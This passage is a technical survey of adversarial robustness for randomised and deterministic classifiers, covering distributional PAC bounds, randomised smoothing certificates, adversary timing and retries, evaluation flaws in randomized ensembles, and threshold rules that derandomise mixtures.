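The noise can come from the world, such as variation in camera angle, or from the defender. A defender who adds noise to every input turns each point the adversary might choose into a distribution centred on that point. The loss then equals the adversary-first risk of the classifier that adds the noise. As long as the adversary cannot predict the noise, the system's design limits them to choosing a distribution, whereas with camera angle that limit is an assumption about the attacker.

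Rounding the input also limits the adversary. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the adversary can change each grey level by at most 4, and the defender rounds every level to the nearest multiple of 64. The adversary can then change a pixel's rounded value only if its grey level is within about 4 of a rounding boundary. If ten pixels are that close, the adversary can produce at most 2^10 = 1,024 different rounded images, compared with up to 9^784 different images without rounding.

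In the June 2024 version of the paper, Ahmadi and colleagues present the model as a common description of added noise and rounding. In the version published at the AISTATS conference in 2025, they instead describe it as a way to unify randomised smoothing with robust PAC learning.

### Learning with k distributions per input

The learner draws n clean examples. For each one, it draws m perturbed inputs from each of the k distributions the adversary could choose, for a total of nmk. For every hypothesis in H and every example, it computes the share of the m perturbed inputs that the hypothesis mislabels under each distribution, and keeps the largest of the k shares. It then averages these largest shares over the n examples and returns the hypothesis with the lowest average.

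The output of this learner belongs to H, so the learner is proper. Ahmadi and colleagues assume an oracle that finds the minimiser, so their results concern the amount of data and not the computing time.

In the 2024 version, both sample bounds take m to be of order log(1/ε)/ε². For a class of VC dimension d, the number of clean examples is of order

- (1/ε) · [d·log(mk/ε) + log(1/δ) + 1/ε] in the realisable case;
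- (1/ε²) · [d·log(mk/ε) + log(1/δ)] in the agnostic case.

The realisable bound ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis with no errors on the perturbed training inputs has a true loss below ε. The agnostic bound ensures that, also with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis has a training loss within ε of its true loss.

Take d = 10, ε = 0.1, k = 1 and δ = 0.05, and set the unspecified constants to 1. Then m is about 230, and the agnostic bound gives

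n ≈ 100 · [10 · ln(2,303) + ln(20)] ≈ 8,000,

or about 1.9 million perturbed inputs. The constants in the paper's appendix are much larger. They raise m to about 24,000 and n to about a million, so the figure of 8,000 shows how the bound scales but is not a recommended sample size.

The proof extends a classical argument by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It introduces a second sample of n examples with its own perturbed inputs. If some hypothesis's true loss and training loss differ by at least ε, then with probability at least 2/5 its losses on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. Comparing the two finite samples is therefore enough. Together they contain 2nmk perturbed inputs, which the hypotheses in H can label in at most (2enmk/d)^d ways.

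For any one of these labellings, we pair each example in one sample with an example in the other and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, along with their perturbed inputs. The difference between the two losses then behaves like a random walk and reaches ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−ε²n/8). Multiplying by the number of labellings and solving for n gives the agnostic bound. This bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, so k appears inside a logarithm. In the bound of Attias and colleagues for mixtures, the corresponding factor is k·log(k).

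One step of the proof looks incomplete. All k shares on an example must be accurate at once, but the proof bounds the chance of an inaccurate share as if there were only one distribution. Covering all k seems to require m of order log(k/ε)/ε², which makes no difference when k = 1. Adding distributions requires few extra examples but much more sampling. With k = 100 and the other values as before, m rises to about 690, n to about 13,700, and the number of perturbed inputs to about 950 million.

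The realisable bound has an extra 1/ε term inside the brackets, so n still grows like 1/ε² when ε is small, compared with 1/ε in ordinary realisable learning. For d = 10 and k = 1, the extra term contributes 100 of about 900 examples at ε = 0.1, but a million of about 1.2 million at ε = 0.001. The term comes from the step that introduces the second sample, where Ahmadi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. A multiplicative Chernoff bound, the usual tool for small error rates, needs only order 1/ε examples for such a step, so the extra term may be an artefact of the proof.

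Despite the 2019 impossibility theorem, a proper learner can succeed here because k is fixed. The classes on which proper learners fail give the adversary more and more weak points around each input. The distributional loss also has no threshold, unlike the loss at level ρ, so if the error probability under each distribution changes by at most 0.01, the loss changes by at most 0.01 too.

### Infinite families

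A defender who adds Gaussian noise faces one distribution for every point the adversary can reach, and there are usually infinitely many such points. Ahmadi and colleagues extend the bounds to infinite families of distributions in two ways, both of which have the learner draw perturbed inputs from only k representative distributions for each example.

If every distribution in F(x) is within total variation distance ε′ of some representative, then h's probability of error under that distribution is at most ε′ higher than under the representative. A guarantee that the loss over the representatives is at most ε therefore becomes a guarantee of at most ε + ε′ over the whole family.

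Alternatively, the representatives may cover the family pointwise: at every point z, the density of each distribution in F(x) is at most the largest density among the k representatives. The error under any covered distribution is then at most the sum of the errors under the representatives, and so at most k times the largest of them. In the realisable case, a guarantee of ε for the representatives therefore becomes kε for the family.

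Covering can give a useful error bound when closeness does not. Let one representative be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and another uniform on the interval from 1 to 2. The adversary can also choose the uniform distribution on the points from 0 to 0.5 and from 1 to 1.5, which is at distance 0.5 from each representative. Suppose h errs on a stretch of length 0.05 in each of these two half-intervals. Its error is 0.05 under each representative and 0.10 under the adversary's distribution. Closeness guarantees only that the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, while covering gives a bound of 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, which equals the actual error.

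The same example shows a problem with the agnostic version of the covering result. According to a lemma in the 2024 appendix, the difference between training loss and true loss is at most kε, but in the example it stays near 0.05 however small ε is. The argument supports a weaker bound, that the true loss is at most k times the sum of the training loss and ε. With ten representatives, this bound is at least 1 once the training loss reaches 0.10, so it no longer limits the true loss.

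### What the average guarantee gives randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing returns the label that a base classifier h gives most often under added noise, here Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In the model, the adversary can move x by a Euclidean distance of at most r, and the Gaussian centred at x represents the Gaussians centred at all the points the adversary can reach, so k = 1. The learner trains on noisy copies of clean inputs and does not have to search for an attack.

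Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space. A hypothesis with zero loss would have to return the same label almost everywhere, so the agnostic bound is the relevant one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

loss under the worst shift ≤ training loss under noise + ε + β, where β = 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1.

The last term, β, is the total variation distance used in Pinot and colleagues' analysis of added noise. The analysis here improves on theirs in generalisation, because the sample size depends on the VC dimension rather than on the number of small balls needed to cover the inputs.

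The guarantee soon becomes uninformative as r grows. With two labels, a coin toss has a loss of 0.5, and β alone reaches 0.5 at r ≈ 1.35σ. Beyond that distance, the bound exceeds the loss of a coin toss even for a classifier that never errs under noise around clean inputs.

The bound so far applies to a prediction from one noisy copy. The smoothed classifier instead predicts the majority label over noisy copies, which can be wrong only if h mislabels at least half of them. Its robust risk is therefore at most twice the loss. Once β reaches 0.25, at r ≈ 0.64σ, this bound is at least 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

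More representatives would reduce β. For r = 2σ, a single Gaussian gives β = 0.68. If the learner uses enough Gaussians for every permitted shift to lie within 0.4σ of one of their centres, β falls to 0.16. In p dimensions, 11^p Gaussians suffice. For a CIFAR-10 image, with p = 3,072, the corrected bound with d = 10, ε = 0.1 and the constants set to 1 gives about 7.4 million clean examples, which is a large but not absurd number. However, the number of perturbed inputs would have more than 3,000 digits, so no learner could carry out the procedure.

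### A certificate for one input

Adding β to the average loss gives a loose bound, because it treats every example as though the shift raised its error by the full β. Suppose the average error under noise is 0.05 and β = 0.20. Doubling the sum bounds the smoothed classifier's robust risk by 0.50. But the majority label at a shifted input can be wrong only if the error under noise around the original input is at least 0.30. With an average of 0.05, at most one example in six can have an error that high, so considering each example separately lowers the bound to 0.17.

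Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, go further and prove a tight guarantee for each input. Suppose the base classifier returns some label with probability p > 1/2 under noise around x. After a shift of length r, it still returns that label with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This probability is exact in the worst case, a base classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. It stays above 1/2 as long as r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within that radius, however complicated the base classifier is. With two labels, p and σ alone do not guarantee a larger radius.

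The total variation distance also gives a radius, since the label cannot change while 1 − p + β < 1/2. The table compares the two radii in multiples of σ.

| Probability p of the most common label | Radius from total variation | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 1.35 | 3.09 |

The radius from total variation never exceeds 1.35σ. The tight radius keeps growing with p, so its advantage is largest on inputs where the base classifier is most consistent.

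On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5, meaning that the smoothed classifier labels them correctly and no perturbation of Euclidean length below 0.5 can change the label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of length 0.5 could change one colour value by half its range. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 pixel image, it would change each by about 0.0013, or a third of one grey level.

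The certificate applies to a single input and requires neither that input's true label nor any assumption about how inputs arise. If an attacker has already moved the input by less than the certified radius, the original would have received the same predicted label. The certificate does not show that this prediction is correct or how often future inputs will have a large radius. The PAC bound covers future inputs, but only on average and with the full β added.

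### A fixed function that the defender can only estimate

The ideal smoothed classifier is a fixed function of its input, but for a neural network nobody can compute the label probabilities exactly. The defender therefore draws noise, runs the network on each noisy copy of the input and counts the labels.

Sampling brings some randomness back into prediction. If the more common of two labels has probability 0.6, the majority of 101 noisy copies is wrong about 2 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 copies the chance of error is negligible. But if the probability is 0.51, the majority of 1,001 copies is wrong about a quarter of the time. Repeated calls on the same input can therefore disagree near the smoothed classifier's boundary, unless the defender fixes the noise draws in advance.

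The certificate also needs a lower bound on p, which can be estimated by sampling only with some confidence. Suppose the defender accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of error and draws 100,000 noisy copies, all of which get the same label. The lower bound on p is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the certified radius is about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify at that confidence, even if p is really 1.

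Increasing σ raises the ceiling but also changes which functions the smoothed classifier can represent. Suppose the true label of a number x is 1 inside an interval of width w and 0 outside it. Even at the centre of the interval, the noisy input stays inside the interval with probability only 2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1. If w is less than about 1.35σ, this probability is below 1/2, and smoothing the true function gives label 0 everywhere.

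*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) describes this effect in PAC terms. Smoothing removes hypotheses from a finite class, which lowers the standard realisable sample bound, log(|H|/δ)/ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, cutting a class from 1,000 hypotheses to 100 lowers the bound from about 99 examples to about 76. But smoothing may also remove the true function. The learner can then still get close to the error of the best remaining hypothesis, but it may no longer reach an arbitrarily small error.

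### The dimension barrier for pixel-wise perturbations

Gaussian smoothing suits an adversary whose perturbations are limited in Euclidean norm. Many image attacks instead limit the largest change to any coordinate, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. If the adversary can change each of p coordinates by up to s, it can move the input a Euclidean distance of up to s√p. A certified Euclidean radius R therefore guarantees robustness only up to s = R/√p.

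The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Certifying it requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 photograph. If the base classifier is right on 99 per cent of noisy copies, the required σ is about 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on the photograph. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so noise with σ = 5.2 leaves almost nothing of the picture. The average guarantee is no better, since a shift of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 gives a β of about 0.92.

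Other kinds of noise do not remove the problem. In 2020, Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise distribution that protects every base classifier against ℓ∞ perturbations of size s must have a typical size of order s√p in nearly every coordinate. That year, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that, for noise that is i.i.d. across coordinates, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks like 1/√p. These limits apply to certificates based on label probabilities under one noise distribution, not to robust learning in general. For example, the 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues has a sample bound with no explicit dependence on p.

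More information about the base classifier can improve the certificate. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposes also measuring how often the base classifier is right under a second noise distribution. This rules out some of the worst-case base classifiers that a single probability cannot exclude. The certified Euclidean radius can then grow like √p, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking. The proof assumes that the base classifier is right on essentially all noise below a certain length, which also grows like √p. Much of the improvement therefore depends on the base classifier already being right almost everywhere in a large ball around the input.

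## Whether the adversary acts before or after the random draw

A random classifier is safer than its members only if the adversary has to choose a perturbation without knowing which member will label it. For example, suppose a mixture has ten equally likely members, each of which errs at exactly one point near every input, and no two err at the same point. A perturbation chosen before the draw fools at most one member, so the mixture fails with probability 0.1 on every input. A deterministic classifier that an adversary can fool on exactly 10 per cent of inputs has the same average error.

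Both have a risk of 0.10 against a single attempt. The table gives the probability that the adversary causes at least one error on a random input as its knowledge and opportunities change.

| Adversary | Deterministic classifier | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the distribution over classifiers, one attempt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sees the draw, one attempt | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Ten attempts, fresh draw each time | 0.10 | 0.65 |
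| Unlimited queries, then one attempt, fresh draw each time | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited queries, then one attempt, same draw throughout | 0.10 | 1.00 |

### What the adversary knows

The adversary-first risk applies when the adversary knows only the distribution of the draw, and the mixture's guarantee then holds in full. The draw must also be independent of the input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) call this assumption crucial in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. If the system computed its random choice from the image itself, an adversary who knew how could try perturbations offline until one made the system select a weak member. The classifier would then be a fixed function of its input, and the robust risk would apply.

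Computers usually generate random choices from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce the choices. If the adversary sees the seed, the draw-first risk applies, and the guarantee is only as good as the average robust risk of the members. A leaked seed therefore does little harm if each member is robust by itself, and the most harm if the members are individually weak and the protection comes only from their disagreement. The hypotheses in Montasser's analysis of bagging can be weak in this way, since their draw-first risk need not shrink as the training samples grow.

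If the classifier makes a fresh random draw on every call, an adversary who queries it before attacking cannot raise the risk above the adversary-first risk. The queries reveal only the distribution of the draws, which the adversary already knows under the definition of that risk. About 740 calls on one input are enough to estimate the classifier's error probability on that input to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

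If the system keeps one draw for many calls, the adversary's queries can reveal which member is in use. With 16 members, four answers are enough to identify it if each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. The draw-first risk then applies, even though the adversary never saw the seed.

Randomness can mislead an attacker who does not expect it, but an attacker who tests for it can weaken that protection. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated both cases. A naive attacker trusted each random answer, while a second attacker submitted every probe repeatedly and discarded those with inconsistent answers, which raised the rate of successful attacks by 16.7 per cent.

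### More than one attempt

For an example (x, y), let s be the highest error probability that any permitted perturbation achieves. If every attempt meets a fresh draw, the adversary's best plan is to repeat the perturbation that achieves s, and at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − s)^N.

The N-attempt risk is the average of this quantity over examples. It is at most N times the adversary-first risk, so a very low adversary-first risk still gives some protection after a few retries. If the adversary-first risk is 0.001, the ten-attempt risk is at most 0.01.

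How much retrying helps the adversary depends on how the errors are spread across examples. With an adversary-first risk of 0.10, the ten-attempt risk can range from 0.10 to 0.65. It is 0.10 when the adversary always succeeds on 10 per cent of examples and never on the others, and 0.65 when every example has the same error probability, as in the mixture of ten.

Unlimited retries can help an adversary more than seeing one draw. Suppose a mixture uses two classifiers equally often, and only one of them has a weak point near the input. An adversary who sees the draw succeeds half the time, but one who keeps submitting the weak point eventually succeeds with certainty. Seeing the draw helps more in the earlier example of linear classifiers whose boundaries touch a circle in random directions. There it guarantees success, while any finite number of blind attempts succeeds with probability zero.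 A defender therefore can't substitute a limit on attempts for a secret seed, or the reverse.

### A security game with one attempt per image

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, define robustness through a game modelled on those in cryptography. The adversary receives a set of labelled images, a limit on the size of perturbations, a number N of attempts, and as much of the classifier's code as the attacker model allows. It can also call two oracles, which are procedures that answer requests:

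- The Classify oracle returns the classifier's label for any input.
- The Attack oracle accepts a starting image, an altered version of it and a target label. It counts a success if the alteration is within the limit and the classifier returns the target label.

The adversary may submit only one candidate for each starting image. The game ends after N submissions, and the adversary's score is the fraction that succeeded. The Attack oracle is needed because the same altered image may fool a random classifier on one call and not on the next, so the classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples.

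With two labels and N equal to the number of images, the best attacker's expected score is the adversary-first risk on those images. For smaller N, the attacker can choose which images to start from. If the deterministic classifier is vulnerable on 100 of 1,000 images, an attacker with full knowledge and 100 attempts picks those 100 and scores 1.00. Against the mixture of ten, every image is equally hard to attack, so the expected score is 0.10. Spreading the errors evenly therefore helps the defender when attackers can choose their starting image, but hurts when they can retry.

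The game excludes retries on the same image. Sharad and colleagues introduced this rule so that attackers could not inflate their score with trivial variants of one success. For a random classifier, the rule also prevents the attacker from retrying until a draw is favourable, so a classifier that does well in the game may still be vulnerable in a system that accepts repeated submissions.

Their experiments tested three defences that randomise the image before classification. One of them adds noise to each pixel and then removes fine detail. At a suitable level, the noise improved accuracy against attackers who knew the network but not the defence. This is weak evidence about the adversary-first risk, which assumes that the adversary knows the defence. Attackers who knew both the network and the defence defeated all three defences, though more randomness forced them to work harder or make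 larger changes to the image.

### The argument that randomness helps persistent attackers

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recommend that designers avoid randomness whenever they can. Their attacker submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one error to succeed. They call its advantage the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

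If a random classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. Fixing the seed once gives a deterministic classifier that returns the same label however often the attacker repeats the input, so it is right all N times with probability p over the choice of seed. Since p^N is never larger than p, the fixed version does at least as well on average.

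Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They ran the base network on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results to simulate repeated predictions. When predictions were repeated, smoothing with fresh noise was less accurate than smoothing with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per prediction. Voting over many copies reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the majority vote of 101 copies is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one error in 50 predictions is about 64 per cent.

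The argument applies only to an attacker who repeats one input. An attacker who varies the perturbation can do better against a fixed draw than against fresh draws. With the mixture of ten, a fixed draw has one weak point near each input, and an attacker who tries all ten candidates is certain to find it. Against fresh draws, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 0.65. Fixing a seed therefore does not give the same protection as a deterministic classifier with low robust risk.

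Lucas and colleagues tested whether fixing the seed harms real defences by comparing random and fixed versions of three defences under gradient-based attacks. For randomised smoothing, the two versions had about the same accuracy once each prediction used five or more noisy copies of the input. The results were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks.

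The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. It classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly with fresh noise, but only 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83 per cent, and using three worked as well as fresh noise. DiffPure kept most of its measured robustness with one fixed pattern, but it lost 21 percentage points, which is too much to claim in general that randomness contributes nothing.

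The loss could mean that fresh noise had protected the classifier, or that it had prevented the attack from finding weaknesses that were already there. Later work makes the second explanation more plausible. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) traces the apparent robustness of diffusion-based defences to inaccurate gradients and to evaluation protocols that try only one random purification of each attacked image. The version published at NeurIPS in 2025 reports that these defences collapse once the evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission. Because the paper corrects the gradients as well as the protocol, the collapse does not measure the effect of retries alone.

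### Why randomness makes evaluation harder

A failed attack gives only an upper limit on accuracy, since a better attack may succeed. Randomness makes this limit harder to interpret because it makes gradients noisy, weakens attacks that rely only on the classifier's outputs, and often requires evaluators to design a new attack for each kind of randomness.

With deterministic classifiers, Lucas and colleagues could search a grid of points within a small slice of the input space and check whether gradient-based attacks found the same vulnerable images. On an undefended network, one run of such an attack found 92 per cent of the vulnerable images known from all searches, and the grid found 98 per cent. On a network whose defence disrupts gradients, the attack found 63 per cent and the grid 95 per cent. The larger gap shows that the defence had hidden errors from the attack without removing them.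 A random classifier has an error probability at each grid point instead of a yes-or-no answer, so the same check would need many calls per point.

Fixing the seed in randomised smoothing invalidates the certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise patterns can optimise against them. In these experiments, attackers who knew the patterns did no better than those who didn't, at least with five or more copies. This is some evidence of robustness to the attacks tried, but it doesn't replace a certificate.

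### When expected accuracy is the right measure

In reply to Lucas and colleagues, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say that they measure a different quantity, the expected accuracy of a classifier, which in practice is its long-run average performance. This is the right measure if each input arrives once or if the harm is proportional to the number of errors.

In the opening example, either classifier makes one error on average in ten attempts on a random input. The deterministic classifier fails all ten times on a tenth of inputs, while the mixture fails on about one attempt in ten on every input. If a spammer sends the same message to 10,000 mailboxes and each delivery does equal harm, only the average matters. If the message carries malware and a single delivery compromises the whole network, the probability of at least one error matters, and it is much higher for the mixture.

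Limiting how often one person can query the classifier does not always limit the adversary's attempts. An adversary who puts a sticker on a traffic sign gets a new attempt each time a car passes, even if each car passes only once.

### How the evidence for mixtures changed

The experimental evidence for mixtures once looked strong. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 mixture of Pinot and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.55 under one attack, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training. Under another attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the mixture's accuracy was 0.18 higher.

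Dbouk and Shanbhag then examined the standard attack used for evaluation, which follows the gradient of the members' average loss. They proved that for linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking an averaged classifier that may not belong to the mixture. The resulting perturbation can fail to fool any member even when another perturbation would fool some. They designed an attack that considers each member individually, and proved that for linear classifiers it finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists, provided all members classify the original input correctly.

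They trained new mixtures with the 2020 method and tested them both ways. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training alone | Mixture, standard evaluation | Mixture, new evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
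| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

In every row, an apparent gain of more than ten points became a loss. Running the standard attack from several random starting points did not reveal the problem. Under the new evaluation, the best policy was always to use the adversarially trained network.

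A simple calculation confirms that the standard figures were too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that the method's second network has a robust risk of 1, so an adversary can fool it on every image. The first network has a weight of about 0.9. On the 45.7 per cent of images where it withstands attack, the adversary can still fool the second network, so the mixture's accuracy is at most 0.9. On the remaining images it is at most 0.1. The overall accuracy is therefore at most about 46.5 per cent, well below the measured 61.1 per cent.

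The 2022 paper also tested a mixture of three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87 per cent of the perturbations designed against the others, but the mixture's accuracy fell from 43.4 per cent under the standard evaluation to 14.9 per cent under the new one. Networks that resist attacks designed against each other may still be fooled by a single perturbation designed against several of them.

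These results discredit a training method and an evaluation, but mixtures may still help. In the 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag train each new network on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new network, so that it does not become completely vulnerable. Under the stronger evaluation, a mixture of five ResNet-20 networks trained this way reached 47.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.0 per cent for one adversarially trained network. Five networks trained independently reached 45.8 per cent, so most of the gain did not require the new method.

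The mixture's more convincing advantage is that it needs less computation. With four ResNet-18 networks, the mixture and a deterministic ensemble that combines all four outputs had almost the same accuracy, at 52.1 and 52.2 per cent, but the mixture runs only one network per prediction, a quarter of the computation. These comparisons measure expected accuracy with a secret draw, so they do not show how the mixtures perform when the adversary can retry.

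### What a designer needs to establish

The choice between a randomised and a deterministic predictor depends first on whether the random draws are secret and fresh. Sharad and colleagues generate a new random key for every prediction and stress that the adversary must not be able to guess it. If the adversary may learn the draw, the member of the mixture with the lowest robust risk is at least as good as the whole mixture, so the designer can use that member every time.

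If the draws are secure, the designer needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make and whether one success is enough. Any limit on attempts has to count near-copies as well as identical submissions, because a successful image usually still works after a few pixels are changed. It also has to cover submissions from different accounts if the same attacker can control them.

The number of attempts then determines how low the error probability must be. To keep the chance of any success on an input below 10 per cent, a random classifier needs an error probability per attempt of at most about 1 per cent for ten attempts, or about 0.01 per cent for a thousand.

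## Whether a deterministic classifier can always match a random one

Without an adversary, a random classifier's ordinary risk is the average of its members' risks, so at least one member does as well. Meunier and colleagues conclude that randomising does not lower the best achievable ordinary risk. The same holds for the draw-first risk, but a mixture can have a lower adversary-first risk than every classifier in it. Any deterministic classifier that matches such a mixture must come from outside the set of members. One always exists when there are two labels, but may not when there are three or more.

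### Turning probabilities into a threshold

Let p(x) be the probability that a random classifier gives x the label 1. For any α between 0 and 1, the threshold classifier h_α returns 1 if p(x) > α and 0 otherwise. It uses no randomness. In their 2023 paper, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues relate the two kinds of classifier by

adversary-first risk of the random classifier = average over α in [0, 1] of the robust risk of h_α.

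An average cannot be lower than every number being averaged, so some threshold classifier has a robust risk no higher than the random classifier's adversary-first risk.

For an example x with correct label 0, let a be the highest value of p in U(x). The adversary's best perturbation causes an error with probability a. The threshold classifier h_α errs somewhere in U(x) exactly when α is below a, so it fails for a fraction a of all thresholds. If the correct label is 1, let b be the lowest value of p in U(x). The adversary can then cause an error with probability 1 − b, and h_α errs somewhere in U(x) whenever α is above b, which is a fraction 1 − b of all thresholds. Averaging over examples gives the identity.

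Gnecco Heredia and colleagues claim equality only if p is continuous or takes finitely many values, and otherwise state that the left side is at least as large as the right. The restriction looks unnecessary, because if p approaches b without reaching it, the outcome can change only at α = b, and a single threshold does not affect the average.

In an example with two equally likely inputs, one with each label, the adversary can lower p to 0.3 on the label-1 input and raise it to 0.4 on the label-0 input. The adversary-first risk is then (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55.

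| Threshold α | Label-1 input | Label-0 input | Robust risk of h_α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | robustly correct | error | 0.5 |
| From 0.3 to just below 0.4 | error | error | 1 |
| 0.4 or more | error | robustly correct | 0.5 |

The average over thresholds is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.55, as the identity requires. Most thresholds do better than the random classifier, but a badly chosen one does much worse. The theorem guarantees that each data distribution has a good threshold, but it does not identify that threshold.

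### What the threshold rule looks like

For a mixture of M classifiers, p(x) is the total weight of the members that return 1, so h_α is a weighted vote with cut-off α. Varying α gives at most 2^M different votes. If the weights are equal, there are only M, and the kth returns 1 when at least k members do.

With two equally weighted members, the rules are "either" and "both", and the mixture's risk is the average of their robust risks. In Meunier and colleagues' example of three points on a line, f₁ gives label 1 to everything left of −1/2 and f₂ to everything right of 1/2. The "either" rule has a robust risk of 1. The "both" rule returns 0 everywhere because no point is in both regions, and its robust risk is 1/2. The mixture's risk is therefore 3/4.

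Mixing can still help despite the theorem, because the threshold rule may not belong to the designer's original class. This happens in the earlier example with four points in the plane, where the best linear classifier has robust risk 1/3 and a mixture of two linear classifiers has 1/4. One point has label 1 and probability 1/2, and the other three have label 0 and probability 1/6 each. Both classifiers in the mixture are robust on the label-1 point. Wherever the adversary moves a label-0 point, at least one of them returns 0. The "both" rule therefore has robust risk 0, while the "either" rule errs on all three label-0 points and has robust risk 1/2.

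The "both" rule assigns label 1 to a wedge, the overlap of two half-planes, which no linear classifier can represent. Mixing helps a designer limited to linear classifiers, but a designer who can also use a wedge does far better without randomness.

For a classifier that adds noise to its input, p(x) is the probability that the base classifier returns 1 on a noisy copy of x. The rule h_α is then randomised smoothing with the cut-off α in place of 1/2, and this change can make a large difference.

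Suppose a base classifier on the line returns 1 only inside an interval of width σ, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.2σ. Half of the inputs are at the centre of the interval with label 1, and half are far away with label 0. Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns 1 after noise is added. At the centre p is 0.383, and the adversary can lower it to 0.376. The random classifier, which returns 1 with probability p, then errs with probability 0.624 on the label-1 inputs and almost never on the others, so its robust risk is 0.31. Ordinary smoothing returns 1 only when p exceeds 0.5, so it returns 0 everywhere and has a robust risk of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduces the robust risk to 0.

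Gnecco Heredia and colleagues write in their conclusion that randomised smoothing is at least as robust as noise injection. This example shows that the claim is true only if the designer can choose the cut-off.

### When mixing cannot improve on the base class

A classifier's decision region is the set of inputs that it labels 1. If the union and intersection of any two decision regions in a class are also in the class, then mixtures of finitely many members cannot achieve a lower risk than single members can.

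A weighted vote with cut-off α returns 1 at a point exactly when some group of classifiers in the mixture, with total weight above α, all return 1 there. The inputs on which every classifier in a group returns 1 form the intersection of their regions, and the vote's region is the union of these intersections over all such groups. Since the class is closed under unions and intersections, it contains every such vote, and by the threshold theorem at least one of them is as good as the mixture.

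Thresholds on a line that all face the same way satisfy the condition, because the union or intersection of two half-lines pointing in the same direction is one of the two. This agrees with the earlier result that mixing thresholds never helps. Half-planes do not satisfy it, since two of them can intersect in a wedge. Neural networks of a fixed size probably do not satisfy it either, because computing the union or intersection of the regions two networks label positive generally takes a larger network.

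Mixing may not help even when the condition fails. If some classifier in the class already has zero robust risk on the data, no mixture can lower it, whatever the shape of the regions.

### The best classifier among all functions

The condition holds for the class of all measurable functions, which contains every classifier whose errors have well-defined probabilities. With two labels, randomness therefore cannot lower the risk below what unrestricted deterministic classifiers can reach or approach. There may be no single classifier that reaches this lowest risk, since a sequence of classifiers could get arbitrarily close without any of them attaining it.

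Without an adversary, a deterministic classifier can always match a random one. If η(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1, the best classifier returns 1 wherever η(x) > 1/2, and one can choose its label at each point separately. With an adversary, the loss at x depends on the classifier's labels throughout U(x), the set of inputs the adversary can substitute for x, so one can no longer choose each label separately. The set of inputs that the adversary can move into a given region may also be too irregular to have a well-defined probability in the usual framework.

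Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, solve both problems for two labels and an adversary who can move an input within a ball of any norm. They slightly enlarge the collection of measurable sets and prove that an optimal deterministic classifier exists. The extended version corrects two errors in the conference paper's theorem statements.

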